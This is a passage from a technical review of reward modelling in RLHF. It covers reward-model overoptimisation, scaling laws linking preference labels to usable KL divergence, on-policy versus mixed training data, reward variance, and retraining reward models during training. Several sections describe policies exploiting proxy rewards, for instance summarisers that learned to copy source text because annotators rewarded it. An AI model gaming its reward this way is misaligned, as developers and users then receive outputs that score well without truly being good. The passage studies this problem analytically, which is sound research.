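### Evidence from later training runs

Later studies suggest that a reward model's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted that improvement much better than accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. A developer who picks a reward model from a public ranking may therefore pick the wrong one.

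Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tracked the problem while training a policy on creative writing. Their judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, chose the better of two stories by the current policy. Some reasoned in writing first, while others gave only a verdict. A fixed gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results.

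The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge had reached 542 by that step. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

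The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, which confounds the comparison between them. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured the judges that did the same. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 depends less on that comparison, but it was still measured by only one learned judge.

Cui and colleagues also saw a fixed process reward model lose accuracy during their PRIME runs. By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such decline in a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers, and the policy never learned to earn undeserved reward. A fixed reward model can therefore stay reliable for some time. But the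 run was short, the policy was small, and the questions had definite answers, which a judge can probably assess more reliably than the quality of a story.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimisation either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on labelled pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that quality under DPO and two similar methods also rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The causes may differ, since these methods don't use a fixed reward model to score the policy's new answers.

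### How many comparisons a given distance requires

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable reward depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that it grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the initial policy that the developer allows. In the cost formula, M is N × L for a single round of labelling.

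Their theory starts with a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share ρ of them relevant. Annotators compare M pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of future prompts. The policy then uses the results to choose relevant answers. Its average gain over the initial policy is at most

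σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2ρM)})

The two terms inside the minimum reflect separate limits. The best of n independent normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and a policy that always picks it moves about log n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. The number of comparisons sets the other limit, because M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, of which about 2ρM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the remaining answers, so choosing among those brings no expected gain.

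When K is the smaller term, the gain grows as √K, and more labels don't raise the ceiling. When log M is smaller, extra divergence brings no further gain and may cause overoptimisation. The divergence budget should therefore be about log(ρM). Doubling this budget requires squaring ρM, which means squaring the number of comparisons if every answer is relevant to every prompt (ρ = 1).

The next table shows the approximate budget and maximum gain for ρ = 1, assuming one human judgement per comparison at $0.75 each. The figures omit the small constants inside the logarithm.

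| Comparisons | Usable divergence | Maximum gain | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.7σ | $750 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 4.3σ | $7,500 |
| 1 million | 13.8 nats | 5.3σ | $750,000 |
| 100 million | 18.4 nats | 6.1σ | $75 million |

Going from 9.2 to 18.4 nats multiplies the cost by 10,000 but raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. If the law holds, the early gains from a fixed reward model are cheap, but the labels needed to keep improving the policy soon cost more than any developer could pay.

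The exact numbers are much less certain than the pattern. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues let annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks those answers completely. The resulting guarantee contains log(ρ√(2M)), where the limit contains log(1 + 2ρM). For large budgets and ρ = 1, the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of about √2, so the usable divergence is known only to within a factor of about two. The gap is wider when few answers are relevant. With ρ = 0.01 and a million comparisons, the bounds on the gain differ by a factor of about 1.9.

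A small ρ also reduces the number of comparisons needed to double the budget, from M² to ρM². With ρ = 0.01, a developer starting from 10,000 comparisons needs a million, or 100 times as many. The starting budget is lower too, at about 4.6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 pairs, adding all of a prompt's pairs at once. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, used it to select the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

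For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The gain therefore did not grow in proportion to the data or its square root.

The evidence for the square root of log M over log M itself is weaker. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% in the same test. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. The square-root form fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M was slightly better for the smallest proxy. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% therefore covers only the noiseless tests.

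The theory's assumptions also differ from the experiment. The theory treats all rewards as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. But the experiment tested the proxies on new prompts, so all their gains came from generalising to answers nobody had compared. The gold rewards weren't exactly normal either. On the four prompts the researchers examined, very good answers were somewhat rarer than a normal distribution predicts. The good fit despite these differences suggests that the pattern is robust, but it doesn't confirm the explanation. The fits also concern the height of the peak rather than its location, so the rule for choosing K rests mainly on the theory.

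Besides best-of-N sampling, Aouad and colleagues tested exponential tilting by reweighting the same 8,192 answers by proxy score. This approximates the policy that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences. Actual training can produce answers that would rarely appear among 8,192 samples from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a developer can't use the table's figures as limits for a training run.

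The upper bound is more general, because it applies to any policy that learns about quality only from the M comparisons, including one trained by reinforcement learning. But it assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers break that assumption, since earlier labels have influenced what the policy writes. The squaring rule therefore applies to training with one fixed reward model, and it may not hold for a developer who keeps collecting labels during training.

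## Choosing training data: fit to the current policy or generalisation

Cui and colleagues base much of their argument about cost on the conflict between fitting a reward model to the current policy's answers and making it generalise to later ones. A developer with a fixed label budget faces this conflict when deciding whether to label the policy's own answers, which are often nearly alike, or other models' answers to a wider range of prompts.

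### Two ways to spend 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons, and the policy gives two kinds of answer, familiar and new. The new kind makes up 5% of answers at the start of training and 60% later. Suppose also that the reward model's squared error on each kind is 100/n, where n is the number of comparisons of that kind, so labels on one kind don't reduce the error on the other.

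| Mixture | Familiar | New | Average error at the start | Average error later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on-policy | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Even | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The mostly on-policy mixture has about 22% less error at the start and more than three times as much later. To match the better mixture on each kind, the developer would need 9,000 + 5,000 = 14,000 comparisons, or 40% more. Achieving both fit and generalisation is therefore practical in this example, but it would take many more comparisons if the policy could move in many directions. With ten possible new kinds and 5,000 comparisons for each, the total would be 59,000.

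Some variety in the training data helps even if the policy never changes. Under these assumptions, the error is lowest when the number of labels for each kind of rollout is proportional to the square root of that kind's share of the rollouts. A kind that makes up 5% of rollouts should get about 19% of the labels.

The example probably exaggerates the cost, because labels on one kind of answer usually do help with others.

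### Coverage as a density ratio

Real answers don't fall into two kinds, so theorists measure coverage answer by answer. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the process that generated the labelled data writes answer y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the same probability for the policy. The density ratio is π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The data cover the policy with constant C if

max over x and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C

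Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 in the data and 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 under the policy. The ratios of policy probability to data probability are about 0.33, 1.5 and 20, so C, the largest ratio, is 20. The reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers is at most 20 times its error on the data. If the policy can produce an answer that has zero probability in the data, C is infinite and the limit no longer constrains the error.

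*Global coverage* requires one constant that holds for every possible policy, including one that always writes the rarest answer. In the example, that constant is 1/0.01 = 100. For real text, it is far larger. If each token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 0.5 in the data, the whole answer would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the constant would be at least 10³⁰. Developers cannot get useful global coverage of long answers by labelling more of them. However, the definition treats every text as separate, while a neural network can often score a new answer correctly because it resembles a labelled one.

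*Partial coverage* requires the constant to hold only for policies that training might reach. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a version that includes every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference model. This constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large, because KL divergence is an average and a small value doesn't rule out a large ratio for a particular answer. For example, a policy only 2 nats from the reference model can give 20% probability to an answer that the reference model writes about once in 270,000 tries, a density ratio of more than 50,000.

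### Why a KL penalty reduces the coverage needed

Song and colleagues used these definitions to compare online reinforcement learning with offline contrastive methods such as DPO, which never sample new answers from the policy. They assumed that the labelled answers came from the reference model and that the learned reward was accurate on average over those answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies a reward of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a constant for each prompt.

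An example with three answers shows how DPO can fail. The reference model writes each of the first two answers half the time and never writes the third. The first two both have a true reward of 0, so the best policy also writes each of them half the time. Suppose another policy writes each of them 18.4% of the time and the third answer 63.2% of the time. With β = 0.1, its implied reward for each of the first two is 0.1 × log(0.184/0.5) = −0.1, so the squared error on the reference model's answers is only 0.01. The DPO loss is the same for this policy as for the best one, because it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers that annotators compared. Yet this policy usually writes an answer nobody has evaluated, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

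Online training samples from the policy itself, so the KL penalty applies as soon as the policy writes the third answer. Song and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by assuming that the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. The argument is short. The trained policy maximises its average score minus β times its KL divergence, so it must do at least as well as the reference model, which has no penalty and an average score of at least −R′. The trained policy's average score is at most R′. Therefore

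R′ − β · KL ≥ −R′, which gives KL ≤ 2R′/β

The policy can't leave this region, so the data only need to cover policies inside it. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

- C_global · √ε for DPO
- C_partial · √ε for online reinforcement learning with the penalty.

The result depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. If the third answer could receive an unlimited score, that score could outweigh any penalty and online training would fail in the same way. Song and colleagues consider bounded scores realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. The reward implied by a DPO policy is unbounded because it depends on a log-ratio that grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero.

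However, the guarantee is weak at realistic settings. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20 nats, and the density ratio for a single answer could approach e²⁰, or about 485 million. Without a penalty, as in the PRIME runs, there is no such limit. The theorem helps explain why online training with a penalty can work with narrower data than DPO, but it doesn't establish how many labels are enough.

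An experiment by the same team supports the mechanism. They added a KL penalty, measured on fresh unlabelled rollouts, to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries 50.5% of the time, up from 44.4%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The extra rollouts required computing time but no labels. Published results for standard online reinforcement learning on this task were still better.

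### What happens when developers mix the data

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of this trade-off in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They trained five reward models on the same prompts and changed only the source of the answers. Some prompts had answer pairs from the initial policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the rest had pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models. A larger reward model labelled every pair and served as the true reward.

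| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Replacing the first quarter of the on-policy pairs with outside data lowered accuracy on the policy's answers by 0.4 points and raised it on the other answers by 10.2 points. Replacing the last quarter lowered accuracy on the policy's answers by 2.9 points and raised it on the others by only 0.8.

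These figures give a rough estimate of how much the policy must change to justify a mixture. Suppose a share s of later rollouts resembles the UltraFeedback answers and the rest resembles the initial policy's. The 75% mixture is more accurate than pure on-policy data once s exceeds about 4%, and the 50% mixture overtakes the 75% mixture at about 38%. A developer who expects even slight drift should therefore include some variety in the training data.

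The calculation relies on a weak assumption about how the policy's answers will change during training. The policy may drift toward answers that the reward model overrates and that are unlike any other model's. Training the reward model on other models' answers protects against drift only toward the kinds of answers those data include.

Results from training policies directly on preference pairs also favour mixtures. *AIR* (2025) used four pairs per prompt in every condition. Policies trained on pairs of one on-policy answer and one answer from another model scored 1.38 points higher than those trained on pairs from other models alone, and 2.56 points higher than those trained on purely on-policy pairs. This experiment used DPO, so the result may not carry over to a separate reward model.

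Getting varied answers from the policy itself is difficult. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), raising the sampling temperature or asking the model for diverse answers lowered their quality. As a compromise, Alibaba sampled answers from Qwen models of different sizes with several sampling strategies, according to its *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Sampling is cheap, so another approach is to sample many answers and label only the most useful pair. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) selects two answers that differ from each other and still represent the whole sample.

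If all the answers to a prompt are alike, a developer can compare answers to different prompts instead. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with 40,000 simulated annotations. When the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, comparing them often produced reward models that couldn't improve the policy's answers, while comparing answers across prompts helped significantly. Human annotators may find answers to different prompts harder to compare, so the labels could cost more.

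Commercial developers tend to use on-policy data, but they define the term loosely. According to Lambert, they call preference data on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, even if it doesn't come from the latest version. He notes that the need for such data is "not well documented", but cites the repeated rounds of collection for early Claude models and Llama 2 as indirect support for it.

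### Tests on unseen prompts and unseen models' answers

The better reward models handle unfamiliar prompts and answers, the less variety a developer has to pay for in the training data. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar prompts and answers. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and to 65.7% when some words in the answers were replaced with random ones. Changing the answers therefore reduced accuracy more in this test, but random words are a crude imitation of how a policy's answers change during training.

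Developers can sometimes improve generalisation without buying labels. An influential early example is Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. The layer that produces a reward model's score starts out random, and training it can distort the internal representations (hidden states) that the model acquired from ordinary text. Yang and colleagues kept the language model's original output layer alongside the new one and trained both, with the loss

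(1 − α) · (reward loss) + α · (text-generation loss)

In the simplest version, the second term trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers. The next table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model on held-out data from the training source and on two outside tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Method | Training pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
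| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Average or minimum of three models | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The modified model trained on 40,000 pairs did better on both outside tests than the standard model trained on 400,000, but slightly worse on data from the training source. The 360,000 additional human labels would have cost $270,000 at $0.75 per comparison, so a small change to the loss improved results on the outside tests more than $270,000 of extra labels did. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because adding pairs from one source is a poor way to prepare a model for other sources. The tests also date from 2024 and used small models.

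A reward model that kept the pretrained representations fixed and trained only the new output layer reached just 63.8% on the training source, even with 400,000 pairs. The representations evidently need some adaptation to the preference data.

The choice of pretrained model also matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%.

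*Divergent Paths* (2026) suggests that variety among models and variety among tasks solve different problems. It trained a reward model to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed, then tested it on attempts by a model absent from the training data. The average AUROC, the probability that the reward model ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.795 after training on one model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two models' attempts. It was about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model, so adding the second model's attempts closed roughly 60% of the gap. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the improvement didn't come from new tasks.

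On unfamiliar benchmarks, by contrast, the trained model did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many other benchmarks the training data included. If this holds more widely, a developer can prepare for changes in the policy's style quite cheaply but still has to pay for labels in each new domain.

Having the model reason in writing may also help. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied value models, which predict the eventual reward from a partial answer. A version that reasoned before predicting was modestly more accurate than a standard one on familiar data. Its advantage grew on less familiar data, and its error on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was less than half the standard model's. However, value models do a different job from reward models, and the creative-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues suggest that better generalisation on fixed tests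 may not lead to better policies.

### Whether the reward model and the policy should share a lineage

A good public reward model would save a developer most of the cost of labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models work. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that reward models have trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

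The team first used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, in which each reward model chose from 16 answers generated by a fixed policy. The benchmark score predicted the quality of the chosen answers well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. For PPO, the benchmark scores could be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the good ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained.

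Some high-scoring reward models didn't suit the policy, and the policies they trained were much worse. The strongest cause was a difference in lineage. The policy was Tulu 3, an instruction-following model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Reward models that started from Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve it, even though both versions descend from the same pretrained model. The reward model therefore had to start from a similar stage of later training as well as share the policy's base model. Using different prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning also reduced performance significantly.

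Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. The developer then pays for computing (G) again but reuses public labels, which saves most of the money. But the effect of the prompts suggests that public labels can fully replace new ones only when they cover the developer's own prompts. Following the advice also limits the gains from choosing a better pretrained model, because the best one for scoring may have a different lineage from the policy.

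The evidence for the lineage effect is thin. The team trained only one policy, and technical constraints limited the test to reward models that split text into tokens the same way. The result was the same at a second setting of the KL penalty, so a badly chosen penalty is a less likely explanation. Lambert's book cites the study as its main research evidence for on-policy preference data, but he co-authored the study, so the book doesn't provide independent confirmation.

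More varied training data did help on the benchmark itself. The team trained reward models on two public collections, one stronger on safety and the other on factual accuracy. For every starting model, training on both collections gave a higher average score than training on either alone.

### Why benchmark accuracy may not predict training results

Developers had noticed the problem before these experiments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that existing reward model benchmarks don't accurately predict how well the trained policies perform.

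Distribution shift is part of the explanation, since a benchmark's prompts differ from those used in training and its answers come from other models. But even a reward model that ranks every pair of the policy's answers correctly can work poorly for training, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

Suppose two reward models rank four answers in the correct order, so both are 100% accurate. The first gives scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the second gives 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. They are equally good for best-of-n sampling, because both pick the best answer. But reinforcement learning adjusts the policy in proportion to the differences between scores, which are much smaller under the second model.

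Razin and colleagues measure this spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to a prompt:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are independent answers from the policy. In the example, the variance is 0.085 for the first reward model and 0.0005 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of the order of

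(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

The second model's variance is 170 times smaller, so this lower limit on its training time is about 5.5 times as high. Multiplying all its scores by 13 would remove almost all of the difference, because variance grows with the square of the multiplier. The researchers therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The comparison then reflected how strongly each model distinguished between the policy's own answers, relative to its scores in general.

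On-policy data improved this measure too. In the five mixtures above, reward variance was 0.630 with only on-policy pairs and 0.314 with none. The true reward had a variance of 0.256, so a high variance doesn't mean the scores are realistic.

The team also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but whose rewards had a variance of only 0.111. Policies trained with it improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. During the first two passes over the prompts, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, progress under the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. A less accurate reward model with higher variance can therefore produce better results in a short run but worse results in a long one.

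After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward models, one of which the team built specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The researchers acknowledge that this design partly explains the negative correlation with accuracy.

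Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train policies from two model families, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increases in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

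Checking a reward model against a particular policy costs much less than training it. Measuring reward variance requires several rollouts per prompt but no labels. Measuring accuracy on the policy's answers requires new comparisons. At $0.75 each, 1,000 comparisons would cost about $750 and give a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is enough to distinguish the best and worst mixtures in the experiment by Razin and colleagues (66.0% and 58.7%), but not the best two (66.0% and 65.6%). *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that collecting more answers per prompt within the same test budget helped to predict best-of-n results but made little difference for PPO. Both measurements describe only the policy that wrote the answers, so a developer has to repeat them as training changes the policy.

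## Updating the reward model during training

When a reward model becomes inaccurate on the policy's answers, the developer can stop training or update the reward model. Updates are cheap for tasks whose answers a verifier can check, and PRIME relies on verifiers. For other tasks, the developer has to buy new human labels, make better use of existing ones, or use signals from the models.

### Fresh labels from people

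Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested the most direct approach in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators picked the best of four texts. In the offline version of the experiment, all four came from the initial model, while in the online version annotators kept labelling texts from the current policy during training.

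A schedule set how many labels the team needed before the policy could begin its nth training episode:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/E)²)

N₀ is the number of labels before training, N is the final number, and E is the total number of episodes, which was 2 million. Training paused whenever labeling fell behind schedule. The schedule requires most labels early, when the policy is probably changing fastest. For example, if N₀ were 10,000 and N were 60,000, the team would need 47,500 labels by the halfway point.

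The team trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during training, each after collecting the same number of new labels. Labels were collected faster early on, so about half of the retrainings fell in the first 29% of training. Each time, the team started again from the pretrained language model and made one pass over all the labels so far. In the hypothetical case, the 20 trainings would process about 12 times as many labels as a single pass over the final set.

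The team used the same total number of labels for online and offline training, so the updates didn't require more. In terms of the cost formula, they divided one label budget among many updates instead of buying a full set of labels for each.

Fresh labels made no difference on the two style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy tied with the offline one on positive sentiment and won 52% of comparisons on vivid description. On summarization, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy won 65% of comparisons for news articles and 64% for Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%). Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need very little data. The policy also had less room to drift on those tasks, since it wrote only 24 tokens at a time and the team held its KL divergence to 6 or 10 nats.

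The summary result is uncertain because each figure compares single training runs. The Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with one trained on 30,000. Doubling the labels probably didn't make the policy worse, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the apparent benefit of online labels.

Online collection also made labelling mistakes harder to catch. By the time the team identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Fresh labels also keep a reward model close to what annotators choose, including the shortcuts they take. The summarisation policies learned to copy, taking 71% of their sentences whole from Reddit posts and 98% from news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, perhaps because they treated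 copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that fully online collection wasn't worth the trouble. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training could stop all three. They recommended working in batches, where developers label a set of answers, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then sample the next set from the new policy. Meta later trained Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models, in successive rounds of this kind.

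The earlier one-dimensional example, in which a straight line approximates a reward that peaks at a = 1, shows why a few rounds can be enough. Suppose that in each round the policy's average moves by half the slope of the fitted line. If the line never changes, the average reaches 2 after four rounds and the true gain returns to zero. If the developer fits a new line before each round, the slope shrinks as the policy nears the peak, so the average moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, and the gain reaches 0.498 out of a possible 0.5.

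Collecting labels in batches works because the policy changes only a little in each round. If the developer trains too long between batches, the policy can pass the point where true reward peaks before the next labels arrive.

### Choosing which answers to label

A developer can also reduce the number of labels in each round by choosing the most informative answers to label. Ziegler and colleagues point out that methods from active learning, the study of how to choose training examples, apply directly to batches, with the policy's rollouts as the pool to choose from.

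In the PRIME runs, 1,024 rollouts per round for 200 rounds would form 102,400 separate pairs. Labelling all of them at $0.75 each would cost $76,800, while labelling 5% would cost $3,840. Selecting which pairs to label adds little to the cost, because the reward model has already scored every rollout.

The simplest rule is to label the pairs about which the reward model is least certain, those with a predicted preference probability p near 0.5. However, two nearly identical answers also give a probability near 0.5, and comparing them teaches the reward model almost nothing. A better rule estimates how much a label would influence the reward model's parameters. For a reward model with a single feature, the expected information from one comparison is

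p(1 − p) · (difference in the feature)²

With the example's line, which has a slope of 1, a pair of answers 0.1 apart has p = 0.52 and carries 0.0025 units of information. A pair 1 apart has p = 0.73 and carries 0.197 units, about 80 times as much, even though the reward model's prediction for that pair is more certain.

Both rules can miss pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly with high confidence. At a = 1.5 and a = 2.5, the same line gives the second answer a 73% chance of being preferred, but the true chance is 27%. If the reward model were ten times as confident in its scores, both rules would treat this pair as settled. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates in this way.

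Disagreement between several reward models can reveal some of these mistakes, although models trained on the same labels may share them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* lowers the reward for answers on which the models disagree, which doesn't require buying labels. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team's search for pairs similar to known errors can find mistakes that a reward model makes with high confidence, but only if human labels have already exposed similar ones. A developer who labels selectively should therefore spend part of the labeling budget on randomly chosen rollouts, which also give an unbiased estimate of the reward model's accuracy.

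### Reweighting old labels

The importance weighting that Ackermann and colleagues use to correct for distribution shift needs no new labels. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(y⁺|x) · πᵢ(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)]

where π₁ is the initial policy and πᵢ the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other, the pair counts 1.5 times. The annotator's choice doesn't appear in the formula because it depends on the two answers and not on which policy wrote them. With these weights, the average loss on the old pairs equals, in expectation, the loss on pairs from the current policy.

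The price is a less precise estimate. Let W be the largest possible weight, N the number of labelled pairs, C the largest possible loss on one pair and 𝓡 a measure of the reward model's complexity that shrinks as N grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4W𝓡 + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ))

Both terms grow in proportion to the largest weight, W, but the second shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, N. If W is ten times as high, keeping the second term the same takes 100 times as many labels.

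Long answers make the weights unstable, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy is 1% more likely to write each token, the weight for a pair of 100-token answers is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7. For a pair of 1,000-token answers, it is about 440 million.

To estimate how much data this wastes, suppose the logarithm of each token's probability ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the weights roughly follow a log-normal distribution. For 100-token answers, the weighted pairs are then worth about 13.5% as many equally weighted pairs. For 1,000-token answers, the share falls to about two billionths, so a single pair would dominate the loss. Under these assumptions, the useful share is e^(−4·KL), where KL is the policy's divergence in nats. Exact weights are therefore practical only while the policy is very close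 to its starting point.

Ackermann and colleagues stabilize training by raising the weights to the power 0.001. A raw weight of e⁵⁰ becomes 1.05, so even extreme pairs count almost the same as the rest. This also removes most of the correction that the theory calls for.

The method still produced better policies. The next table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. The second column of results is for policies whose reward model the team retrained twice, after every 100,000 training samples.

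| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Two weighted retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row of the table averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate for the 1-billion-parameter policy rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining the reward model twice increased the total running time from 549 to 653 minutes, or 19%.

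The weights' contribution is less clear. At each retraining, the team also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and adding one weighted retraining raised it to 68.6%. The weights and the retraining together accounted for about one of the nine points gained. The team didn't test a reward model retrained without weights, so even that point may come from retraining alone. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, which also suggests that the exact weights mattered little.

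Weakening the KL penalty from the start did not work as well as the full method, so the timing of the change may matter. Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse, perhaps because the algorithm has to relearn its predictions of future reward for each new reward model.

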